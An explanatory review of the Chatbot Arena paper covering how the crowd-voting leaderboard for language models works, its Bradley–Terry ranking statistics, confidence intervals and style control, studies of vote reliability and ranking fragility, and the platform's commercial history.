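# The Chatbot Arena paper (ICML 2024): ranking language models by human votes

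## The voting platform, the paper and its reception

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in April 2023. Its leaderboard became one of the most quoted rankings in the AI industry, and the project has since become a company worth well over a billion dollars. It changed its name first to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena.

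*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, March 2024) is the main account of how Arena works. It describes the site's rules, the statistical methods that turn votes into a ranking, and some checks on whether the votes can be trusted. The authors built and ran the site, so their assessment of it is not independent.

### Why build another test

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare models. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by two questions. Do the test items stay fixed, or does somebody keep supplying fresh ones? And does the marker check each answer against a known right answer, or ask which answer people prefer? That gives four kinds:

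| | Right answers | Human preference, or a machine's imitation of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh questions | Weekly programming contests, annual exams | Arena |

Most tests of language models use fixed questions with right answers, because such tests are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, and GSM-8K is a set of school mathematics problems. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also use fixed questions, but theirs are open-ended, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judges the answers in place of a person.

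The Chatbot Arena paper makes three criticisms of fixed tests with answer keys. First, the questions are closed, so a multiple-choice exam can't include the back-and-forth of a real conversation. Second, a model may have already trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena together with a Berkeley laboratory, wrote in its policy for the site that developers train their models on most of what is on the internet, which includes published tests. Third, nobody can write an answer key for much of what people ask chatbots, such as one user's request, quoted in the paper, for a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille.

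Of these complaints, only the closed questions and the missing answer keys are reasons to ask people which answer they prefer. Contamination is a reason to use new questions, but new questions can still have right answers. A programming contest, for example, has new problems every week, and its judges can still check whether a program works. Chatbot Arena both used new questions and replaced the answer key with human votes, so the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

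Kiela and colleagues had already argued for live tests with people in the loop in 2021, using DynaBench, a platform for older language-processing tasks. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge its influence. They added open-ended chat and far more participants.

### How a battle works

Each comparison on the site is called a battle. The user begins by writing a prompt, the text sent to a model. Arena doesn't suggest prompts, because the designers wanted variety and thought that people would be keener to take part if they could ask whatever they liked. The site picks two models, sends both of them the prompt, and shows the two answers side by side. The user can vote right away or keep talking to both models until one seems better. The user can vote for either model, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

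Hiding the models' names mostly keeps their reputations out of the vote. A model sometimes reveals its identity during the conversation, most obviously when a user asks who made it, and the vote then doesn't count. Chiang and colleagues search the conversations for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and discard any that contain them. This filter can't detect when a user recognises a model from the way it writes.

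Voters on Chatbot Arena choose between two answers instead of giving marks out of ten, because the authors saw no way to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading scale. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. Choosing between two answers needs no scale, and it is quick, which matters when the voters are volunteers. But a single vote carries very little information. Someone who picks a correct answer over a dangerous mistake casts the same vote as someone who slightly prefers a warmer tone.

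In return, the volunteers get free use of the models, more than 50 of them by early 2024, including some that normally cost money. They don't have to vote, and the site also has a "direct chat" mode with no comparison, so the number of votes can't be inferred from the more than one million visits that the authors report. Before using the site, everyone must agree that the operators may publish the conversations.

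### The first 243,329 votes

Arena's data was unusual more for the number of people who contributed than for its size. By 21 January 2024 the platform had collected 243,329 conversations with votes, covering 50 models, from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three votes per person. For comparison, Chiang and colleagues list the preference dataset that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2022. It has 338,704 conversations from only 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 66,497 conversations from 13,500 contributors.

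Arena's users also wrote longer prompts, averaging 95 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 19 in Anthropic's set and 37 in OpenAssistant's. The models' answers averaged 269 tokens. Users cast one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes whenever the operators added a new model or updated the leaderboard.

The Chatbot Arena paper reports conversations in 149 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Every other language had less than 2%, or under 4,900 conversations, which is little data for ranking 50 models in Russian or Japanese. Overall Arena scores from this period therefore mostly reflect people's preferences in English.

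I would compare the authors' first complaint with the average conversation length of 1.3 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its answer.

Well over half of the conversations must therefore have ended after a single exchange. Users could ask anything, but Arena's data contains little of the back-and-forth that a multiple-choice exam can't capture.

### What the authors claimed and what they conceded

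Chiang and colleagues claim that the prompts are varied enough to cover a wide range of uses and hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and that the crowd's votes agree well with expert raters'. They also claim to turn votes into a ranking efficiently, using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score. They describe Arena as the first open, large-scale platform of its kind, promise to publish more than 100,000 of the votes, and conclude that their checks give the site's credibility "a robust foundation".

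The Chatbot Arena paper lists three fairly serious limitations. The users are probably mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out the latest models. Their prompts come from a chat window and may be quite different from those that companies use in products or specialised fields. The votes also measure helpfulness, not safety, so a model that declines a dangerous request could easily lose to one that complies.

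The first two concessions are hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which states that Arena's prompts accurately reflect real-world applications. In its policy, LMSYS likewise expresses the belief that an open site will attract users who resemble the broader population of language model users. Neither document includes a user survey that could settle the question. The concessions seem more likely to be right, since people with no interest in comparing chatbots have little reason to visit the site.

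In September 2025 the data-labelling company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a rival voting leaderboard with separate rankings by region, profession and age group. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) contrasted Showdown's contributors, who come from more than 100 countries, with those of platforms that draw mostly tech enthusiasts. The contrast favours Scale, but Arena's founders had said much the same about their own users.

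### How the ranking became a milestone

The leaderboard still grew more prominent. On 27 March 2024, a few weeks after the paper came out, Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that Anthropic's Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 on Arena for the first time, under a headline that began "The king is dead". Claude 3 had scored higher in blind votes by Arena's visitors, but the headline presented this as a change of leader in the whole field, as later coverage often did. When Google's Gemini took first place that November, VentureBeat reported it as a win over OpenAI, though its headline warned that benchmarks don't tell the whole story. By December the Wall Street Journal was calling Arena the AI industry's obsession. Developers cared enough about their rankings that in April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it had released to the public.

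Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, used Arena scores to measure how close the top models had become. Its 2025 edition reported a gap of 5.4% between the first and tenth models, down from 11.9% a year before. The field probably was getting closer, but the percentages mean very little. An Arena score has no natural zero, so differences in points can be compared but ratios can't. Chiang and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every model's strength leaves the statistical model's predictions unchanged, but doing so would change both percentages.

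LMArena, which operates the platform, has described its leaderboard more modestly than many readers have. Its introduction for new users presented the leaderboard as a guide to which models people prefer. That is a claim about taste, and readers need further argument to draw conclusions about the models' ability.

### From university project to company

Donations funded Arena in its early years. The paper's acknowledgments list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the sponsors, and Google and Microsoft among the companies that gave partial support. Google's Gemini models were already on the leaderboard. In 2024, LMSYS described the funding as gifts of money, cloud computing credits and credits for using the models, with no conditions attached.

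That arrangement ended in April 2025, when LMArena announced that the team was starting a company. Some members had just graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the site. They admitted that they hadn't fully worked out the business model, but they already had customers in mind, since AI companies, including those that make the models, wanted neutral evaluations. The founders promised that the leaderboard would never favour any company or group that submits a model.

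In May LMArena announced $100 million of seed funding at a valuation of $600 million. Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets, led the round. In September the company launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations. According to LMArena, enterprises, model developers and others pay for detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. The company promised to test every model by the same method and to keep the public leaderboard free of commercial influence.

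Arena now earns money from firms that it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Voters don't know whose answers they are reading, so a customer can't simply buy votes. The subtler worry is that customers buy detailed knowledge of what Arena's voters like, which the company sells as a way to improve models. Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, one of Arena's investors, called the data "an indispensable ingredient" in how leading labs improve their products. A lab that tunes its models to these preferences will tend to rise on Arena, whether or not the models get better at anything else.

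Investors still backed LMArena, which raised another $150 million in January 2026 and announced the funding in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. Roof and Drew reported the $1.7 billion valuation in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The valuation had roughly tripled in seven months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

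Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the paid service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, more than three times the December level. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use and that the income isn't recurring, so the figure is a less reliable guide to future revenue than it would be for a subscription business. In October the company raised another $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *Arena*, a company profile in Preqin's investment database.

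## How the paper turns votes into a ranking

Arena combines hundreds of thousands of votes into a single ranking, even though some pairs of models are rarely compared. The site first used the Elo rating system from chess, then switched to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Until December 2023 Arena gave its models Elo ratings. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts who will win:

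P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. After every game, each player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a number the organisers choose. Surprising results therefore change the ratings more than expected ones.

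The order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two models start on 1,000 points, K is 32, and each beats the other once. The model that wins first ends on about 998.5 and the other on about 1,001.5, though their records are the same. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline, but not for a language model with fixed parameters, whose ability stays the same.

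Arena's ratings fluctuated a lot under this system. Chiang and colleagues tried tuning K, then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and combining the results. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values around each score) were too wide.

Chatbot Arena then switched from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model, which keeps Elo's formula for win probability but doesn't update ratings game by game. Instead, each language model is assumed to have one fixed strength, and the ratings are the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. This requires a complete record of the games, which Arena has. The ratings and their order hardly changed. The switch mainly improved the confidence intervals, which now reflected how many votes each model had.

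The ranking assumes that each model's strength stays fixed, but companies can change a hosted model without telling anyone. Arena therefore began to list dated versions separately. It had previously counted two versions of GPT-4 as one model. Listed separately, they scored 1201 (March 2023) and 1152 (June 2023). Chiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether voters really preferred the March version, because it had left the site before many newer rivals arrived and the voters might have changed too.

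### The win matrix and the formula

The ranking starts from the win matrix, a table of the probability that voters prefer each model to each other model. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs to estimate, and Arena's votes covered them very unevenly. The part of the table that Chiang and colleagues print includes 3,053 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, but only 30 between Gemini Pro and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A win rate estimated from 30 votes has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

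Chiang and colleagues estimate the table by dividing each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair of models. If a pair comes up once in 100 battles, each win in it counts as 100, and the average over all battles is correct in expectation. The operators can therefore show some pairs more often than others without biasing the table.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the 1,225 win rates with 50 strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

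P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The gap a − b between two models' strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Only gaps matter, so the authors fix one model's strength at zero. Multiplying a gap by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo-style points. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, calls the conversion purely cosmetic and describes it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. That gives the chess scale when the strengths are exponents of 10 instead of e.

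Finding the strengths is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Let y be 1 if the voter prefers the first model of the pair and 0 if the voter prefers the second. For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability p that y is 1, and each vote has a cost:

cost = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. The program divides each vote's cost by the probability of showing that pair, adds up the results, and picks the strengths with the lowest total. (The paper's text defines a vote of 1 as a win for the second model, but its printed formulas for the fit treat it as a win for the first. Anyone who followed both literally would get the leaderboard upside down.)

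Dividing by the sampling probability keeps the pairs that the site showed most often from having the most influence on the scores. This is needed because the Bradley–Terry formula is only roughly right. If it were exactly right, the regression would estimate the same strengths from any mix of pairs, with or without the division.

The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. This treats two models that always tie the same as two that each win half their battles against each other, although a user choosing between them might care about the difference. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried two extensions from the 1960s and 1970s that give ties their own probability, and found errors above 10% on Arena's ties. Their own version lets the tendency to tie vary between models, and it cut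 those errors by a factor of about 100.

### When three scores can't fit

Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the score gaps are 1.10 and 0.41, or 191 and 70 points. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds of A beating C are 4.5 to 1. A should therefore win 82% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

The formula can predict Arena's real votes well. GPT-4-Turbo beat the June version of GPT-4 in 68% of battles, and the June version beat Claude 2.1 in 59%. From these two rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time, and the actual rate given in the paper is 76%. Each of the three pairs had more than 2,000 battles.

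Now suppose that A beats C only 55% of the time, perhaps because C is good at the kind of task where A is weak. That win rate requires a gap of 0.20 between A and C, but the gap must also equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, which is 1.50. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates. A different curve wouldn't help, because all such one-score models share a property that Ameli and colleagues describe: if A is at least even with B, and B with C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates, which here is 75%.

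With equal weight on each pair, the regression still produces scores, putting A 108 points ahead of both B and C, which tie. These scores predict that A beats each of them 65% of the time and that B and C split their battles evenly. All three predictions are wrong. B and C tie even though B won 60% of their battles, because C did better against A than B did. Removing A from the site would put B 70 points ahead of C, with no new votes.

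The printed win matrix contains a small cycle. Mixtral beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 51% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time. With 351 to 869 battles per pair, these margins are well within the noise, and three equal scores would fit the results closely. In an appendix, Chiang and colleagues define an alternative score that averages the log odds along every chain of comparisons leading to a model. It matches the Bradley–Terry score when the Bradley–Terry formula holds, and it stays statistically valid when there are cycles. But it gives each model one number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

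Arena has stayed with the simpler model because, according to its *FAQ*, that model has a long record with paired comparisons, is fast, and is easy for the operators to extend with other factors.

### What a gap in points means today

The same formula converts gaps between leaderboard scores back into win rates. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for 23–29 November 2026, with 1527 points.

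| Place | Arena score | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 17 | 1490 | 55.3% |
| 30 | 1482 | 56.4% |

These win rates count each tie as half a win. If voters saw the first and thirtieth models side by side, the formula predicts that the thirtieth would take about 44% of the votes. In early September the top scores were even closer. IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 twelfth with 1489, an 18-point gap that corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. By contrast, in the paper's printed matrix, GPT-4-Turbo won at least 68% of its battles against each of the eleven other models. Because the leading models are now so close, the size of the error margins matters much more than it did in early 2024.

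### Intervals that stay valid when the formula is wrong

Textbook confidence intervals for a logistic regression assume that the formula is true. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" intervals instead, which rest on results by Peter Huber (1967) and Halbert White (1982). The variance of the estimated strengths has the form

C⁻¹ × S × C⁻¹

divided by the number of votes. C, the bread, measures how sharply the total cost rises as the strengths move away from the best fit. S, the filling, measures how much individual votes actually vary in the direction and force with which they pull on the strengths. If the formula were exactly right and every vote had equal weight, C and S would be equal, and the expression would reduce to the textbook one. If the formula is wrong, S picks up the extra scatter, and the intervals remain valid in large samples.

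The intervals are valid, though, only for the strengths that the regression would find with unlimited votes and every pair equally common. In the example with A, B and C, more votes would narrow the intervals around 108, 0 and 0, but the scores would still not show that B beats C 60% of the time. The intervals also account only for chance in which votes came in, not for the possibility that Arena's voters have unusual tastes.

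The paper compares these sandwich intervals with bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the votes and recomputing the scores. On a replay of 213,576 real votes, the two methods gave nearly identical results. The sandwich intervals were larger in small samples but more stable, and became slightly narrower in large ones, so Arena adopted them. In a simulation with 20 trials per setting, the intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, whatever the number of models. But the simulated votes were generated from the Bradley–Terry formula with invented strengths, so the simulation couldn't test the intervals when votes don't follow that formula, and only the theory supports them in that case.

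### From intervals to ranks

A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Out of 50 ordinary 95% intervals, two or three would miss the true value on average. The paper therefore widens the intervals so that they are likely to all be right at the same time. With the wider intervals, there is at most a 5% chance that any model gets a worse rank than its true one.

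The rule can rank a model too high. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, so it is hard for other models to be clearly above it. In the week of 16–22 November, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Neon third, with 1513 ± 9 points from only 5,555 votes. The top of its interval was 1522 and the bottom of the leader's was 1517, so with those margins the paper's rule would have ranked it joint first.

Arena later replaced this rule with two figures. The raw rank orders models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. The best place follows the old rule, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit. The spread is more informative than the old rule, which gave only the best place. But the raw rank separates models that the data can't distinguish. In that November week, for example,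 the models in seventh, eighth and ninth place all had 1503 points.

Arena's announcement also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a surprisingly loose test. That week, Gemini 4 Carbon's score interval ran from 1517 to 1537, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 1500 to 1512. These intervals don't overlap, but the models were tied by Arena's definition because both could have ranked third. Carbon could have been that low because its interval overlapped with those of two other Google models, and third was the highest Opus 5.5 could have been. Comparing the score intervals directly is a better way to judge whether two models are tied.

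### Choosing which models meet

Votes are scarce, so the paper proposes active sampling, which picks the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. For each pair, take the variance V of its estimated win rate per vote and the number n of votes so far. The chance of showing the pair is then proportional to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

This is roughly how much one more vote would narrow the pair's interval. If two pairs have equally noisy votes, but one has 10 votes and the other 100, the rule shows the first about 30 times as often.

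Chiang and colleagues tested the active sampling rule on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, active sampling needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, active sampling needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, or 5% more.

The authors call the improvement substantial, and it is for the win matrix. But the leaderboard reports scores, and for those the rule saved 800 votes, less than a day's voting at the time. The choice of the next pair matters much less for scores because each score already draws on all of a model's battles and, indirectly, on other models' battles. The rule is also designed to improve the win matrix, not the scores. Outside audits later examined the separate question of how often the live site actually showed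 each model.

### Style control

Voters may reward an answer for being long or nicely formatted as well as for what it says. Arena's style control tries to separate these effects by adding terms to the same regression:

log odds that A wins = a − b + β × (difference in style)

Each feature of style, such as length, has its own β, which the regression estimates along with the models' strengths. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of their battles. The plain formula would put it 35 points ahead. If longer answers win at about that rate across the whole site, the adjusted version attributes the lead to length and gives the two models equal scores. The regression can do this because answer lengths vary, which lets it compare battles in which a model wrote more than its opponent with those in which it wrote less.

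Arena-Rank, the program LMArena has published for computing its leaderboards, includes these extra terms. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar approach for systems with several parts. In their Agent Arena project, for example, the regression estimates separate strengths for a language model, the tools it uses and the software framework around it.

Style control assumes that style and substance can be separated, which is questionable. An answer can be longer because it is padded or because it covers a case the other answer missed. If voters liked the extra content, the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved. It also corrects only for features someone chose to measure, so a flattering tone would still count towards the score unless there were a term for it.

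### How few votes can change the order

Confidence intervals indicate how much the scores might change with another random batch of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader if they could choose which ones. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms each change they report, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

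Removing two of 57,477 published Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by one preview version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it rose from second to first. Upsets like these have a lot of influence because each vote affects the scores in proportion to how surprising it is. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning has nearly twice the effect of a loss in an even match. The paper's screening for abnormal voters wouldn't help much here, since it looks for people with strange voting records rather than single strange votes.

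Removing three votes changed the top five. On MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions explain the difference. These may contribute, but MT-Bench also ranked only six models, which may have left wider gaps between their scores, and the same study found that close scores are easier to flip. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was also enough to change which team came first.

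I read this mainly as a warning about headlines. If the top two models are nearly tied, some tiny set of votes will always separate them, and readers can already see from the overlapping intervals that they shouldn't trust the order. But intervals don't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where only one model ranked first by the interval rule, and it lost that status after they dropped a small fraction of the votes.

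Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena votes, their method changed the leader by dropping five votes, reversing three or adding nine. They then required the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. For 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, it took 19 dropped votes instead of two, still only 0.03% of the data.

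The overall order was much more stable. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes they expected to disrupt it most, the new ranking still had a correlation of about 0.985 with the old one by Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had changed places. Reversing 30 random votes changed almost nothing. Removing one well-connected model, along with its 6% of the votes, had a much larger effect, changing the ranks of 28 other models, some by as many as ten places.

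## Tests of the prompts and the votes

Arena's statistics only summarise votes, and the value of those votes depends on what people ask and how well they judge the answers. Chiang and colleagues checked both, and other researchers have since repeated some of the checks with more data.

### How varied the prompts are

To measure how varied the prompts were, Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic. An OpenAI program converted each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A second program reduced each list to five numbers, and a third identified clusters of at least 32 prompts with similar lists. GPT-4-Turbo then named each cluster based on ten of its prompts.

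The prompts fell into 600 clusters. The largest held only about 1% of the prompts, and the sixteen largest together held about 10%. Their topics included wordplay, poetry, cooking, pet care, sports and database queries.

No narrow topic dominates, but clusters this fine would look small almost whatever people asked. Six hundred equal clusters would each hold 0.17% of the prompts. The method also separates related subjects, such as basic Python, Python games, web development and database queries. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 400 clusters, then grouped those into eight broad subjects. Programming and AI made up about 30% of the prompts, so the topics ranged widely but tilted heavily towards the interests of software developers.

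Many prompts are also repeats. Between November 2024 and April 2025, one developer's models received 197,217 single-turn conversations from Arena, and about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. The share peaked at 26.5% in March. Fewer prompts recurred from one month to the next. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Most prompts were therefore still new, as the paper's case against fixed tests requires, but a developer who kept one month's prompts would have seen some of the next month's in advance.

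Some repeated prompts are of little use for comparing models. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a puzzle that users pass around to catch models out, and more than 1,000 plain greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with about 73% of all battles, although the two replies to a greeting can hardly have differed much.

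### Whether the prompts separate strong and weak models

Chiang and colleagues next tested whether the prompts were hard enough to tell models apart. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics, collected answers from GPT-4 and the open-weight model Llama-2-70b, and had GPT-4-Turbo choose the better answer.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Python game programming | 96.7% |
| C and C++ multi-threading | 86.7% |
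| Database queries | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
| Wordplay | 58.3% |
| Travel plans | 58.3% |
| Films | 53.3% |

With thirty prompts, the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points either way, so GPT-4 is clearly ahead on only the top three topics, where its lead is large. On Arena's scale, a 96.7% win rate is a lead of about 585 points, and 53.3% is a lead of 23.

One weakness of this test is that its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is closely related to one of the two competitors. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, saw this kind of bias when a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged 23 models and ranked an earlier version of itself first. The test also did not involve the voters. It shows that an LLM judge can identify the weaker model on some Arena prompts, but not that the people who wrote those prompts noticed the difference.

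The same two models can be 23 or 585 points apart depending on the subject, so the overall score depends on how often each subject comes up. The paper doesn't pursue this, but Jung and colleagues found it in the 2025 votes. They ranked the models separately in 53 subject areas and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20.

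### Whether voters agree with experts

The paper's main evidence that the votes are reliable is a comparison with expert raters. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

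The crowd agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on one pair of models and 79.4% on the other. The authors call this high agreement. They attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, and the crowd's extra disagreements to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These percentages need a baseline, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who both vote for it 80% of the time will agree on 68% of battles even if neither reads the answers. The paper gives each rater's win rate for GPT-4-Turbo, from which the chance level follows. If one rater picks it with probability p and another with probability q, they agree by chance with probability

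p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The paper doesn't make this calculation. Its win rates give these results:

| Raters | Llama-2-13B battles: actual | By chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles: actual | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The crowd's agreement with the experts ranged from slightly below chance to 12 points above it. With 160 battles, each agreement rate has a margin of error of six or seven points, so only the 83.1% is clearly better than chance. The experts didn't do much better on the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, agreeing with each other only about four points more often than chance.

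The calculation treats every vote as a choice between two models, so the result depends on how the authors counted ties. Suppose that 20% of the crowd's votes and 10% of expert 1's were ties, that each tie counted as half a win, and that two raters agreed on a tie only if both chose it. The 75% in the first row would then fall to 63%, and the crowd would look considerably better. The published win rates all match whole numbers of battles out of 160, but half of the agreement rates don't, so the authors probably left out a few battles when they calculated agreement.

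Voters can often disagree on single battles and still rank the models in the same order. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of battles by the crowd's votes and 87% and 89% by the experts', which puts its lead at about 255 points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts. Careless voting pulls every win rate towards 50% and so narrows the gaps between models without reversing their order, though a taste that voters share, such as a liking for long answers, can reverse it. The expert check couldn't reveal much about shared tastes, because the better model was obvious in both pairs it used.

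### Votes on right and wrong answers

A more direct check is to see whether people vote for the correct response on questions with known answers. Jung and colleagues did this with mathematics prompts from 2025. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the answers and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed.

In 23% of these battles, or roughly 490, only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. The mistakes that Jung and colleagues inspected often involved complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. Both answers were correct in another 67% of battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Correctness clearly matters a lot to Arena's voters, but in most of these battles it didn't distinguish the two answers, and something else decided many of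 the votes.

Surge AI's review was much less favorable, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. In one of its two examples, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In the other, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from The Wizard of Oz.

The examples are real mistakes, but the 52% is hard to use. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won or how it handled ties. If each vote were a choice between two answers, a 52% disagreement rate would mean that Arena's voters did worse than a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% for mathematics. Close battles or a mismatch over ties could produce such a figure even if the voters were fairly careful. Surge AI also sells human evaluations by its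 own raters, so it gains if developers stop trusting volunteers.

### Finding abnormal voters

Some visitors don't vote in good faith, or don't read the answers at all. Chiang and colleagues proposed a statistical test to find them, which compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred the model that a user chose, the vote gets a p-value of about 0.1. The test then adds up

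M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

over the user's votes, and flags the user if M is higher than ordinary voting would plausibly produce. Ten votes with p-values of 0.1 give a total of 46, above the limit of 35 for ten votes at the stricter of the two settings in the paper. Ten votes with p-values of 0.2 give 32 and pass. The program checks at five random moments within a user's first 100 votes, so that nobody can time their behaviour around it.

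The formula as printed gives low p-values only to surprising votes for the second model in a pair, where "second" refers to a fixed numbering of the models. Any vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M, however odd the vote is. The model numbered first overall comes first in every pair, so votes for it could never raise suspicion.

To try out the test, the authors picked 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users who had each cast at least 50 votes.

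| Setting | Abnormal users flagged | Ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (stricter) | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| 0.3 (looser) | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

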